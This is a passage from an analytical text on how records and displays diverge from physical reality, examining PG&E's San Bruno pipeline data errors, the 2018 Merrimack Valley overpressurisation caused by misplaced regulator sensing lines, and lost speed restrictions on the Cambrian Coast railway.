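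Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that a segment gets 40 for T, 30 for C and 50 for G. If the register lists the pipe as seamless and D is 10, L is 36.5. If it lists a badly welded seam and D is 90, L is 44.5. A second segment with a likelihood of 40 and equal consequences would rank above this one in the first case and below it in the second. If the pipe is wrongly listed as seamless, the program would put the two segments in the wrong order even with correct arithmetic, and an auditor who repeated the calculation from the same database would get the same order.

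The formula also gives little weight to design and materials. They count for only a tenth of the total, so the worst possible score for D adds only ten points, and a correct record might not have moved the San Bruno segment far up the list. The NTSB criticised PG&E's program both for relying on incomplete and inaccurate information and for neglecting the risk from design and materials. It told the company to base a new risk model on its actual leaks and failures, and it wanted federal auditors to compare each operator's leaks and failures with its risk model. This comparison works like a residual for a whole company. If the model predicts hardly any weld failures and several occur, either the model or its data must be wrong.

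The choice of inspection method probably mattered more than the ranking. PG&E examined the segment with external corrosion direct assessment, in which technicians take electrical measurements from the surface to find damaged coating, then dig at suspicious places. This method can find corrosion but not seam flaws. According to the NTSB, a pressure test, in which the operator fills the pipe with water above its working pressure, probably would have exposed the bad weld. A corrosion survey would have been a more reasonable choice if the pipe really had been seamless.

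PG&E later argued that its data errors had not contributed to the accident. The argument has some force if it refers only to the word "seamless". If a clerk had corrected that word to the usual factory weld for large pipes, which engineers generally trusted, the entry would have been right for most of the segment. Operators could also assume that flaws from manufacture and construction would not grow. (The NTSB recommended allowing this assumption only for pipes that had passed a test at 1.25 times their maximum pressure.) PG&E could therefore have corrected the seam type and still chosen the corrosion survey.

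A record showing six short pieces of pipe, one with a visibly unfinished weld, would have been much harder to ignore. So if we test an agent by replacing the record with the ground truth and letting it choose again, the result depends on how much of the truth we include. Correcting only the existing field might not have changed the decision, but adding the missing pieces to the record probably would have.

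### A pressure limit that followed the rules

The same properties also determine how much pressure a pipe can carry. Leaving out a correction for high temperatures, the federal design formula is

P = (2St / d) × F × E

where S is the yield strength of the steel, t the thickness of the wall and d the diameter. F is a safety factor for the location, which is 0.5 in a suburb such as San Bruno, and E is a factor for the type of seam, which is 1 for seamless pipe. The values in the GIS give 2 × 42,000 × 0.375 / 30 × 0.5 × 1, or 525 psi.

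If an operator doesn't know the strength of the steel and hasn't tested it, the rules for the formula set it at 24,000 psi. If the type of seam is unknown, E is 0.8 for large pipes. With these values and the same wall thickness, the design pressure drops to 240 psi. Both results are correct for their inputs. The San Bruno pipe failed at a pressure well above 240 psi and well below 525 psi.

PG&E did not have to use this formula. Its *Report of Pacific Gas and Electric Company on Records* (2011) explains that an operator could also rely on a pressure test or, for pipes from before July 1970, on the highest pressure at which the pipe had operated between July 1965 and June 1970. The last method is often called the grandfather clause. The company added that nothing in the NTSB's public reports up to then suggested that it had set the limit for the San Bruno segment improperly. The limit may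 well have complied with the rules, but compliance showed that it was consistent with the pipe's operating history, not how close the weld was to failure. Smith had made the same point about proofs of software.

### What the records search found

In January 2011 the NTSB urged PG&E to search for all drawings, specifications and test reports on those of its lines in populated areas that had no operating limit based on a pressure test. The records had to be "traceable, verifiable, and complete", and PG&E was to calculate a new limit from the weakest part of each line. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered the search.

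The scale of the search shows how scattered the evidence was. Hundreds of employees and outside workers, some in shifts around the clock, gathered, scanned and analysed about 1.25 million records. PG&E also asked more than 37,000 current and former employees and contractors whether they had relevant documents. By March 15 it had the following results for 1,805 miles of pipe.

| Best evidence found | Miles | Share |
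|---|---|---|
| Complete record of a pressure test | 1,018 | 56% |
| Partial record of a pressure test | 133 | 7% |
| Pressure test listed in a 1968 filing to the regulator | 59 | 3% |
| Past operating pressure only | 455 | 25% |
| Still under review | 140 | 8% |

Even the first row may include untested pipe. PG&E counted a test record as complete if it contained the operator's name and the pressure, duration and medium of the test. For about 270 of those miles, the length of pipe in the test report didn't match the length in populated areas, so PG&E still had to establish whether the test had covered all of it. A partial record generally gave only the pressure and the operator. PG&E had found test records for 93% of the pipe from July 1970 or later but only 31% of the pipe from before July 1961, when California began to require tests.

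The CPUC accepted that PG&E had found test records for 1,210 miles, the sum of the first three rows. But it saw no evidence that the company had searched its drawings for the data needed to calculate a limit for the remaining pipe, and concluded that the report did not appear to comply with the order. PG&E objected that neither agency had defined "traceable, verifiable and complete", and that regulators should judge old records by the rules in force at the time. That second argument is reasonable as a legal defence, but it has no bearing on whether the pipes were safe.

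PG&E had also used the GIS to decide which 1,805 miles to examine. The staff then worked from the underlying documents, which avoided copying the GIS's errors about strength or seams. But the search would have missed any pipe that the GIS had misplaced or left out, like the water company's bypass.

The table gives the share of pipe that has documents, but those documents can be wrong, as they were for Line 147, which runs through the city of San Carlos. After reviewing PG&E's validated records, the CPUC allowed a maximum pressure of 365 psi on the line in December 2011. The line leaked in October 2012, and during the repair PG&E realised that the pipe in the ground did not match those records. KCET's *PG&E Fined $14 Million for Pipeline Ethics Violations* explains that the pipe had a weaker type of weld, which allowed no more than 330 psi.

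PG&E did not correct its filing until July 2013, and then presented the change as minor. It attributed most of the delay to a long, good-faith effort to work out the right limit. The regulator fined the company $14.35 million, according to Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties. PG&E had already checked these records once, in a review prompted by eight deaths. But that review compared documents with other documents, and workers saw the pipe only because it leaked.

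Under federal rules in force since July 2020, an operator that lacks adequate records of a pipe's properties must test the material when it digs up the pipe for some other reason. For each group of similar pipes, it must run tests at no fewer than one excavation per mile, or at 150 excavations if the group is longer than 150 miles. If the results differ from what the operator expected, it must test more. Since the crew has already dug the hole, the check costs much less than a separate excavation.

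### Classifying mismatches

Yair Wand and Richard Wang (1996) give a general definition of such errors in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*. People use an information system so that they don't have to observe the world directly. A deficiency is a mismatch between the view of the world they can infer from the system and the view they can get by looking. This is close to the meaning of divergence used here, and it judges the data against direct observation.

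Wand and Wang treat recording as a mapping from states of the world to states of the system. Let R(x) be the entry that the system should contain when the true state is x. Readers can recover the true state only if every state has an entry and no two states share one. Data can fail in four ways:

- **Incomplete representation:** The designers provided no entry for some real state. For example, a menu of seam types may have no option for a partly welded seam.
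- **Ambiguous representation:** Two different states have the same entry, so R(x) = R(y). If a register allows only one pipe type per segment, a uniform segment and one with a few odd pieces look alike.
- **Meaningless state:** The system allows an entry that corresponds to nothing in the world, such as a pipe with a negative wall thickness.
- **Garbling:** The design is adequate, but somebody enters the wrong value. The result may be meaningless, or it may describe a real state other than the true one.

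Delay can also produce a mismatch, by leaving a stale entry.

The "seamless" entry was garbled, and it described a pipe that PG&E could hardly have bought. The NTSB found that no American manufacturer qualified under the industry's standard was making 30-inch seamless pipe when the company built the line. The database alone contained enough information to raise suspicion. A query for seamless pipes larger in diameter than any made in the year they were installed would have found the segment without excavation. The query could not have established what was in the ground, but an agent that ran it could have flagged the entry.

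How to classify the missing pups depends on the software. If a clerk could have divided the segment into short pieces, omitting the pups was garbling. If the database accepted only one type of pipe for the whole segment, its design was ambiguous, and even a careful clerk would have omitted them. Both problems call for a search of old job files or an inspection, but the ambiguous design also requires a change to the database.

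### Accuracy and fitness for use

Wand and Wang's definition counts a mismatch whether or not anybody uses the data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (1996), Richard Wang and Diane Strong started from the people who use data. They collected attributes that people associate with good data, had 355 business-school alumni rate the importance of each, and reduced the list to 15 dimensions in four groups. Accuracy belongs to the intrinsic group, along with believability, objectivity and reputation. The contextual group depends on the task and includes completeness, timeliness and relevance. The third group covers how the data are presented, including whether they are consistent and easy to understand, and the fourth covers whether users can access them securely.

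Applied to the San Bruno segment, some of these dimensions give very different results.

| Dimension | The record for the San Bruno segment |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The type of seam was wrong. |
| Completeness | The record omitted the six short pieces. |
| Timeliness | The type of pipe had not changed since 1956, so faster updates would not have helped. |
| Believability | PG&E trusted the entry enough to repeat it to investigators after the explosion. |
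| Consistency | "Seamless" was a normal value in the right field. |
| Accessibility | Staff could look up the GIS entry easily, while the older evidence lay scattered in paper files. |

The GIS's users would probably rate it well on the dimensions in the last three rows. Here these qualities made the error more dangerous, because people are more likely to use data that they can find easily and have no reason to doubt. An average score over all the dimensions could therefore rise while the risk also rose. Wang and Strong measured what users consider important, so their results can't show which dimensions prevent accidents.

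Completeness also depends on the decision. A record of a pipe's location and diameter may be complete enough for sending a repair crew to the right street but badly incomplete for choosing between a corrosion survey and a pressure test. *Information Quality for Effective Asset Management*, a review of research on buildings and infrastructure in the University of Cambridge's repository, concludes that accuracy alone cannot support the functions of asset management. It also finds that the digital documents builders hand over at the end of a project still have quality problems, so the owner starts with a poor baseline. The San Bruno record was also poor from the start, because it omitted the pups that the construction crew could see.

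### Why registers go wrong in ordinary organisations

PG&E's records became known because of a disaster, so they may be worse than usual. Lin, Gao and Koronios (2006), in *Validating a Data Quality Framework in Engineering Asset Management*, studied organisations that were not selected because of an accident. They conducted 30 interviews at two large Australian water utilities and several of their subcontractors, with people ranging from senior executives to technicians and data operators. They also read manuals, job descriptions and training documents, and cross-checked conflicting accounts.

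Delay was one of the main causes of bad data. One manager blamed it for most errors, since field staff "might wait a week" after a job to complete the work order on the computer. By then they may have forgotten details, and they are no longer next to the equipment. Lin and colleagues point out that the farther away someone enters the data, the more tempting it is to type anything the system will accept. If the system requires a value, staff may therefore enter a plausible wrong one where they would otherwise have left an obvious blank.

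Field workers also had little reason to record data carefully. Some had filled in forms for years without hearing what was done with them, and had concluded that "if they did nothing, nothing happens". They didn't know how the company would use the data or what a breakdown cost it, though they agreed that knowing would motivate them. Training was also limited. When one organisation introduced a new asset management system, it sent a few employees to a three-day workshop and then had them train everyone else. Many people said they had taught themselves what they knew.

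Manufacturers didn't always supply data in a usable electronic form, and sometimes the data didn't match the equipment delivered. The utilities also recorded the same asset in several systems, typically a map for its location and a maintenance database for its history, and had trouble keeping these synchronised. An agent has to read both to notice when they disagree. Staff also often neglected to calibrate sensors and to check whether their signals had reached the control system intact.

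Commercial data-cleaning software, designed mainly for customer databases, offered little help. It could look for duplicate names or badly formatted addresses, but according to Lin and colleagues, none of the available tools could verify when a company had acquired a pump, or whether a technician catching up on paperwork had entered the right repair. Such programs can still catch impossible combinations, such as the one recorded for the San Bruno pipe, but not a wrong value that is possible.

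The study is 20 years old, covers two utilities and records what people said about errors. Lin and colleagues called it a very preliminary validation of their framework. It is good evidence of how errors arise, but it doesn't show how many there are. The San Bruno search doesn't show this either, because PG&E measured how much pipe had documents. Counts of shop stock give much firmer error rates. A fair count for asset registers would require someone to inspect the assets listed in a random sample of entries. That is affordable for pumps in a building but very expensive for pipes under roads. Sampling pipes at leaks is cheaper but may overstate the problem, because pipes that differ from their records could also be more likely to leak.

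### What ISO standards ask for

ISO 8000, a series of data quality standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), would leave much of the San Bruno problem to the company. It distinguishes three kinds of quality. Syntactic quality means that data follow the specified format, semantic quality means that they correspond to what they represent, and pragmatic quality means that they suit their use. The entry recording the pipe as seamless had good syntactic quality but poor semantic quality. It was unfit for choosing an inspection method, though it would have done no harm in a list of pipe diameters.

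Other parts of ISO 8000 cover how organisations exchange data about products and equipment. They describe how to label a value with its source and date, and with statements about its accuracy and completeness. A buyer can then see who vouches for the strength of a pipe. Those statements may be mistaken, and the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for pipe records or require anyone to dig up a pipe to check them.

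ISO 55013:2024, one of the standards for managing physical assets, advises organisations to manage data as an asset too, by identifying what data their decisions require, setting quality requirements, assigning responsibility and looking after the data from creation to disposal. This addresses several of the Australian findings, such as field workers not knowing what their forms were for. But the standard is guidance, and each organisation decides how accurate its data should be, how often to compare them with the equipment and what an agent should do with an unverified value.

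The standard leaves these choices open because it has to work for a hospital, a railway and a gas company, and an error rate that is harmless for office chairs could be disastrous for valves. But an organisation can have clear responsibilities and regular reviews and still have the wrong pipe in its database. The NTSB's recommendations had a similar limit. The agency asked for federal inspectors to verify that operators had a procedure for ensuring complete and accurate data, but an operator can have such a procedure and still have inaccurate data.

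### Grading a record by its evidence

Surveyors of buried utilities have a more practical way to deal with uncertain records: they grade each line on a drawing by how its position was determined. The American standard is ASCE 38, which the American Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002 and revised in 2022. The British standard, PAS 128, was published in 2014 and also revised in 2022. Both use four main levels. The last column below gives the horizontal accuracy in the 2014 edition of PAS 128.

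| Level | Evidence for the position | Horizontal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| D | Existing records, or in the American standard also people's memories | Undefined |
| C | Records compared with visible features such as manholes and valve covers | Undefined |
| B | Detection from the surface, for instance with ground-penetrating radar | From ±150 mm at best to undefined |
| A | Somebody exposed the utility and measured it | ±50 mm |

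The grade describes the evidence for a line's position, so a line at level D may still be exactly where the drawing puts it. One pipe can have different grades along its length, with level A where a crew has dug a hole and level B between the holes. PAS 128 divides level B further, and the lowest of these grades, B4, covers a line that surveyors have reason to believe exists but could not detect. The drawing shows the route as assumed. An ordinary register would probably contain either a normal line or no line, and in both cases the reader would not learn that someone had looked and found nothing.

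An agent can use such grades to decide what to assume. In the pipeline formula, a strength and seam type confirmed by tests would allow 525 psi. If the same entries came only from an old accounting record, the agent could treat them as unknown and use the cautious values, which give 240 psi. Without the grade, a more intelligent agent could doubt an entry for 30-inch seamless pipe, but it could not tell whether a recorded strength had been tested or guessed by a clerk.

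American rules on lead in drinking water already apply part of this idea to pipe material. Water companies must classify the pipes that connect buildings to the main, and one category is "lead status unknown", so a clerk who doesn't know the material doesn't have to guess. The companies must notify people served by pipes in that category, as well as those with known lead pipes.

If a gas company assumed the lowest strength wherever it lacked a test, it would have to cut the pressure in many sound pipes, and customers could lose their supply on cold days. PG&E warned in 2011 that an abrupt change in the rules could cause widespread interruptions. Grades help to limit this disruption because they show which pipes need a cautious assumption and where a test would be most useful.

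Utility grades mainly cover whether a line exists and where it runs. For San Bruno, the seam would have needed its own grade. A crew can expose a pipe, measure its position to within a few centimetres and cover it again without examining the weld. The location would then be graded level A, even though the seam type still came from an accounting record. Grades also need dates, because a measured depth is no longer correct if builders later raise the road.

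The grade also has to be copied along with the value. The San Bruno data passed from accounting records to survey sheets and then into the GIS, and a value can look more official after each step even if no one has gathered new evidence. The NTSB found that a large share of the database's values for the line were still assumed, unknown or wrong. If the software has no field for the source, users can't tell an assumption from a measurement once it has been entered.

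Grades also apply only to items that have entries, so they could not have revealed the six pups or the pressure-sensing lines that were missing from a gas company's work plans in Massachusetts in 2018.

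## The Merrimack Valley gas regulators

Those sensing lines belonged to a regulator station in Lawrence, one of 14 that supplied gas to Lawrence, Andover and North Andover in the Merrimack Valley. On September 13, 2018, the station's two pressure regulators responded as designed to a real drop in pressure in a pipe that no longer supplied anyone, and sent high-pressure gas into a network with more than 8,000 customers.

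### How a regulator controls pressure

A pressure regulator is a valve that adjusts itself to keep the main it supplies at a chosen pressure, called the set point. It senses the pressure through a narrow pipe, called a sensing line, that connects it to the main. If people turn on their stoves and the pressure falls below the set point, the valve opens wider and lets in more gas until the pressure recovers. If the pressure gets too high, the valve closes a little. This is feedback control, because each movement of the valve changes the reading that determines its next movement.

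Crump (2023), in *Merrimack Valley Gas Explosions*, compares such a regulator to a thermostat. The regulators in Lawrence used gas pressure to move the valve, without a computer or electricity. The pressure in the sensing line was their whole model of the gas network. Crump explains that this line has to join the main some way downstream, because turbulence near the valve would distort the reading. The line can therefore end up on a different pipe from the one the valve supplies.

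According to the NTSB's accident report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), gas reached the station at about 75 psi above atmospheric pressure (psig) and left it at about 0.5 psig. Engineers usually express such low pressures as the height of a water column, here 12 inches. Homes on this old network had no regulators of their own, so gas reached their stoves at the same pressure it had in the street.

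In a simplified model, let s be the set point, m the pressure in the sensing line and u how far the valve is open. The valve then moves at the rate

du/dt = k(s − m),

where k is a positive constant. As long as the line is on the live main, opening the valve raises m, so the gap s − m shrinks and the valve comes to rest. On a pipe that the valve no longer supplies, m doesn't depend on u. If that pipe loses pressure, the gap never closes and the valve keeps opening until it can open no further.

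### What happened on September 13

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource, was replacing cast-iron mains in South Lawrence with plastic ones. In late 2016 it finished laying a plastic main along South Union Street, but left the sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue regulator station on the old cast-iron main. This did no harm at first, because the two mains were connected and had the same pressure. City paving restrictions then delayed the project for more than a year. When work resumed, crews made 12 connections to the new main without trouble. The next job had the same kind of instructions, but it was the first that also required the crew to cut off the cast-iron main.

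A Columbia Gas coordinator and four contractors did this work about half a mile from the station. Shortly before 4 p.m., they closed the valves on a small bypass pipe between the two mains and cut the pipe, and the cast-iron main began to lose pressure. According to the NTSB's early recommendations, *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018), a pressure drop of about a quarter of an inch of water column was enough to make the regulators open further. As the pressure kept falling, they opened completely.

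Within minutes, the crew saw the gauge on the plastic main rise above the expected reading, and a fitting blew off into a worker's hand. While they were plugging the leak, they heard sirens and saw smoke in several directions. High-pressure gas had entered homes through pipes and appliances built for about half a psi. Most of the damage came from fires that started at gas appliances, but several houses exploded.

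An 18-year-old died when the chimney of an exploding house fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Another 22 people, including three firefighters, went to hospital, and seven more firefighters had minor injuries. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to evacuate. Columbia Gas shut off 10,894 customers, some of them as a precaution, and took three months to restore service to most of them.

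### Why the backup regulator failed too

The station had two regulators in series. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Incident Report* (2022) gives their set points as 11 inches for the primary one, called the worker, and 14 inches for the backup, called the monitor. The monitor normally stayed open. If the worker stuck open and the pressure climbed to 14 inches, the monitor was supposed to start closing. Each regulator had its own sensing line, but both lines ended on the cast-iron main. When that main lost pressure, both readings fell far below 14 inches and the monitor stayed open.

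Tests after the accident found no defect in either regulator. The station also complied with federal rules, which require that no single incident, such as an explosion or a vehicle crash, affect both the regulator and its backup. An industry code adds that damage to one sensing line must not disable both regulators. Two separate lines satisfy this requirement, but they give no protection if somebody cuts off the pipe they both connect to.

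Comparing the two readings would not have revealed the problem, because both errors came from the same dead pipe. Agreement, like a residual of zero, shows only that two errors are equal. If the live main is at 70 inches and the dead one at zero, both readings are 70 inches too low and still agree. The station's two instruments therefore gave only one independent measurement. Agreement between sensors is good evidence against separate faults, such as one instrument drifting, but almost no evidence against an error with a common cause. The same limit applies to the statistical comparisons that power grid operators make.

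When one event makes several components fail, engineers call it a common mode failure. Such failures limit how much safety a backup can add. Suppose, with invented figures, that each regulator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by itself. If these failures are independent, both regulators will fail in one case in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that disables both, the total rises to about 101 in a million, and making each regulator ten times as reliable would lower it only to about 100. Moving one sensing line to another part of the live network would reduce the risk much more, as long as the same job couldn't cut off both places.

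A more sophisticated controller might have detected a sign of trouble even in the misleading readings. The sensed pressure kept falling as the regulator's valve opened further. Crump notes that a regulator can't distinguish high demand from an abandoned pipe, and at first the two do produce similar readings. But a reading near zero with the valve fully open is hard to explain by demand alone. It suggests a broken main or a misplaced sensor, and in both cases adding more gas is dangerous.

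### Where the information was

The field engineer who planned the work relied mainly on the company's GIS database, which didn't show sensing lines. The standard drawings of regulator stations didn't show them either. NiSource later listed six other sources that did:

- a book of critical valves, files on completed work, historical maps and project close-out files, all at the Lawrence Operations Center;
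- a database with electronic copies of the close-out files;
- books that technicians in the Measurement and Regulation department carried in their vehicles.

A supervisor in that department told investigators that only the newest stations had drawings of the lines. He said of the old record books, "we call them our bibles", although employees were no longer supposed to have them because the books might be out of date. He had sometimes found them more current than the new drawings. NiSource maintained that paper records of the Winthrop Avenue lines were available at the Lawrence Operations Center, where the engineer worked and the company prepared the plans.

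In Lawrence, correct information existed but didn't reach the person making the decision, whereas at San Bruno the register held a wrong value. The engineer told investigators that he had planned the job without looking at drawings of the sensing lines. He didn't know whether his department had access to them, though he believed that Measurement and Regulation did. That department maintained the lines, but it reviewed plans only if the project engineer thought the work affected it. So an engineer who had not looked at the drawings decided whether the people who knew about the lines would see the plan. The plan went through at least two formal reviews, and Measurement and Regulation signed neither.

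Other employees did know that the sensing lines had to be moved. In an October 2016 email to the department, the construction leader in Lawrence mentioned "eventually moving the static lines to the new outlet piping" (static lines are sensing lines). The recipient had left the company by the time of the accident. The construction leader signed the reviews and never objected that the plan left out this step. The engineer later said in an affidavit that he had discussed sensing lines with Measurement and Regulation and had understood that he needed to do nothing more. The company didn't require staff to document such conversations, so the NTSB could not establish exactly how the departments had failed to make a plan.

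NiSource partly blamed the delay, because nearly all the project's staff had changed by 2018. The NTSB concluded that the delay made no difference, since the same instructions would have caused the same accident two years earlier. The instructions were just as dangerous in 2016, but the people who knew about the lines were still on the project then and might have moved them anyway. Either way, the job was safe only if someone remembered to move the lines, because no work order included that step.

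The company also knew how the regulators would behave. In 2014 one of its crews in Kentucky narrowly missed a sensing line while digging, and a company notice the next year warned that breaking or isolating such a line could cause a "catastrophic event". The notice required crews to consult Measurement and Regulation before digging within 25 feet of a regulator station. The work in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away, so the rule didn't apply. The rule was meant to prevent digging damage, but closing a valve on a connected pipe could disable a sensing line from any distance.

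### The pressure in the live main

An independent measurement of the pressure in the plastic main, which was now supplying the customers, could expose the error. Instruments were measuring the pressure in the live network, but none of them could close the regulators. The control room in Columbus, Ohio, could monitor the network but could not operate its valves remotely.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
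| 3:57 p.m. | The monitoring system records a sudden rise in pressure. |
| 4:04 p.m. | The first high-pressure alarm sounds, at 15.02 inches. |
| 4:05 p.m. | A second monitoring point sets off an alarm, at 16.94 inches. |
| 4:06 p.m. | The controller calls the technician on duty in Massachusetts. |
| 4:11 p.m. | A resident makes the first emergency call. |
| 4:30 p.m. | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears gas rushing through the regulators and shuts them off. |

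The controller reacted within two minutes of the first alarm, but technicians then had to drive out and check 14 stations to find the one responsible. Faster diagnosis in Columbus would have helped only if someone had already been at the right valve.

The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities concluded that gauges on the new main would have shown the excess pressure. According to the NTSB, the crew had such a gauge and saw its reading rise. This supports the department's choice of measurement but shows that a gauge alone was not enough. The department also found that the people monitoring the pressure weren't adequately qualified to recognise abnormal conditions, and that the company had no measures at the work site or the station to control such conditions.

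The check could reveal the problem only after the crew closed the bypass valves, when the pressure in the sensing lines began to diverge from the pressure in the plastic main. The crew said they had confirmed normal pressure throughout the network before removing the bypass. They were probably right, because the two mains were still connected, and for two years the sensing lines would have matched a gauge on the plastic main. If the crew had closed the valves and then waited before cutting the pipe, with one person watching the gauge and another standing by at the station, they could probably have reopened the valves and restored the pressure in the sensing lines.

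The NTSB wrote in its 2018 recommendations that until about four years earlier Columbia Gas had required a technician with a gauge to monitor this kind of work. According to the more cautious final report, one current and one former employee remembered technicians helping in this way, but investigators found no document that established a general practice, and NiSource denied that there had been one.

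Columbia Gas was also wrong that night about whether it had shut off the gas. At 7:24 p.m. it reported that it had closed the critical valves and thought it had isolated the network. Almost three hours later, a reading at a house in Lawrence showed that there was still gas in the pipes. Crews eventually found a partly open valve at another station and closed it at 6:26 the next morning.

### El Paso and other precedents

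Almost the same accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, on August 9, 1977. The Southern Union Gas Company was replacing part of a cast-iron main and closed the valves at both ends of the section. The regulators' sensing lines were connected to that section. When the pressure there fell to zero, the regulators opened and sent high-pressure gas into more than 750 customers' lines across seven blocks. Appliance flames burned out of control and started fires, but nobody died or suffered a major injury.

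In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, a backhoe tore off a regulator's sensing line. The regulator opened, and fires destroyed 12 buildings. The NTSB describes seven earlier accidents since 1969 in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure networks. In three, workers' mistakes let the gas in, and in another, water from a broken main flooded the station. These accidents show that several kinds of single event can defeat this type of protection. The list includes only accidents the agency investigated, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

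### Recommendations and new rules

The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that NiSource complete its records, have all relevant departments review plans, assess the risks of every change, and monitor gas pressure continuously during work on mains, with people or equipment ready to shut off the supply. NiSource then located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs.

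The agency also wanted licensed professional engineers to approve such plans. Massachusetts passed a law requiring this in December 2018 for gas work that could pose a material risk to the public. The benefit is uncertain in a case like this one. Two licensed engineers had signed off on the South Union Street project without examining every step. A formal stamp would have made one engineer responsible for the whole plan, but that engineer would still have had to find out about the sensing lines.

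Another recommendation was a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The NTSB concluded that this would have identified the error. That is plausible even with incomplete drawings, because engineers who ask what happens when a sensing line loses pressure will also need to ask which pipe it is on.

Columbia Gas rebuilt the damaged network as a high-pressure system with a regulator at each customer's meter, so one mistake at a station is much less likely to affect thousands of homes. In its remaining low-pressure networks, the company added slam-shut valves, which close completely if the pressure gets too high. These valves also need a pressure reading from the live main. If a valve's sensor were on an abandoned pipe, the valve would stay open.

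The national rules have taken longer. In 2020 Congress ordered the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator, to tighten them. PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023) proposed that companies keep traceable, verifiable and complete records of whatever is critical to pressure control, and make them available to anyone who designs or supervises the work. It also proposed a formal process for assessing changes. Speicher's *The Distribution Rule Advances* (2026) explains that the records would include the locations of sensing lines, and that a qualified person would have to monitor the pressure on site during any construction that could overpressurise the network. An advisory committee endorsed the core proposals in May 2026, mostly with conditions. PHMSA's *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (2026)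 shows that the agency was still drafting the final rule after the committee met and planned to publish it on December 14, 2026, more than eight years after the accident.

New or altered low-pressure stations would also need secondary protection against excess pressure. Speicher reports that PHMSA is considering clarifying that companies may use the same method twice. Winthrop Avenue already had two regulators of the same type, so the value of the second device will depend on whether the rule also requires companies to place its sensor where one mistake can't affect both sensors.

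## Missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast railway

Signallers on the Cambrian Coast railway in north-west Wales relied on a genuine but outdated confirmation, unlike the regulators in Lawrence, which responded to a pressure reading from the wrong pipe. On the morning of October 20, 2017, the signallers' screen showed seven speed restrictions in force, but the signalling computer had lost all of them the night before. Four trains ran without the restrictions. Nobody was hurt, but one train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h.

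### How a speed limit reaches the driver

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and, along the coast, to Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have been the British pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System, which replaces signals beside the track with radio messages. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes the system in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train a movement authority (permission to travel along a particular stretch of track) and the speeds allowed there. The driver sees the maximum speed on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it.

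The agent in this case is the radio block centre (RBC), the computer that sends these messages. Its digital model includes the track layout, train positions, permanent speed limits and any temporary speed restrictions. In 2017 the RBC kept the permanent limits in memory that survives a restart, but the temporary restrictions in volatile memory, which a restart erases.

Signallers entered temporary restrictions at the terminal of a separate system called GEST. Its server saved a copy in a database and sent the data to the RBC. The RBC reported back which restrictions it held, the server compared these with the signallers' entries, and the terminal displayed the result as coloured flags on a map of the line. RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), explains that white meant a restriction was prepared but not yet in force, green that the system had confirmed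 it was being sent to trains, and red that an error had occurred.

All seven restrictions were on the coast line, where they gave people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. If someone at a crossing can see 100 metres along the track, a train at 30 km/h covers that distance in 12 seconds, and a train at 80 km/h covers it in 4.5 seconds.

### The night of October 19 and the next morning

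Shortly after 11 p.m. on October 19, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had given up and that now belonged to another train. The RBC restarted, as it was designed to do after such a conflict. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year, and the staff followed their usual procedure. Trains received no movement authorities during the restart. Before unlocking the RBC, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list. The screen showed them all with green flags, and the unlock button was active. At about 11:19 p.m. the last three trains of the day continued their journeys.

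The restart had erased the restrictions from the RBC, and GEST had not reloaded them. Passenger services resumed at 7:17 a.m., and the drivers of the first three trains over the affected line reported nothing. At about 10:02, the fourth train, the 8:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, ran at roughly 80 km/h through the 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. Its driver then reported a fault in the speed information, and a technician found that the RBC wasn't sending temporary restrictions to any train.

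Restarting the RBC and the GEST server didn't help. While staff ran the trains by spoken and written instructions, an engineer from the supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), advised the technician to clear the GEST database and re-enter the restrictions by hand. The driver of a test train confirmed that the restrictions appeared in the cab, and normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m.

### Why the screen was wrong

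The screen's designers meant it to display what the RBC held, not just what the signallers had typed. The green flags did come from the RBC's own report, but that report dated from before the restart.

The program on the GEST server had several parts, called threads. One exchanged messages with the terminal, and another with the RBC. A third, the Operation thread, compared the data and passed it in both directions between them. Laboratory tests indicate that the Operation thread had stopped. The first two kept exchanging messages with the terminal and the RBC every half second, so both connections appeared to be working, although no data passed from one to the other.

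The Operation thread was supposed to reload the restrictions into the RBC. It was also designed to update the terminal, but only when something had changed. When the thread stopped, the restrictions were not reloaded, and the terminal kept displaying its last status, which concealed their loss.

| Place | Restrictions on the morning of October 20 |
|---|---|
| Signallers' printed list | Seven |
| GEST screen | Seven, all with green flags |
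| RBC memory | None |
| Messages to trains and displays in the cabs | None |

The printed list gives the commanded state (what somebody has ordered), and the last two rows give the effective state (what is actually in force). The signallers needed to compare the commanded restrictions with those in the RBC at that moment, but they were actually comparing them with the list the RBC held at the last update before the restart. Both lists contained the same seven restrictions, so the check succeeded even though the RBC's current list was empty.

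A display that shows the commanded state is wrong whenever a command fails, as with the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. The GEST screen was better designed because it normally showed the state actually in effect. But once its data were stale, it was no more informative than a copy of the signallers' orders.

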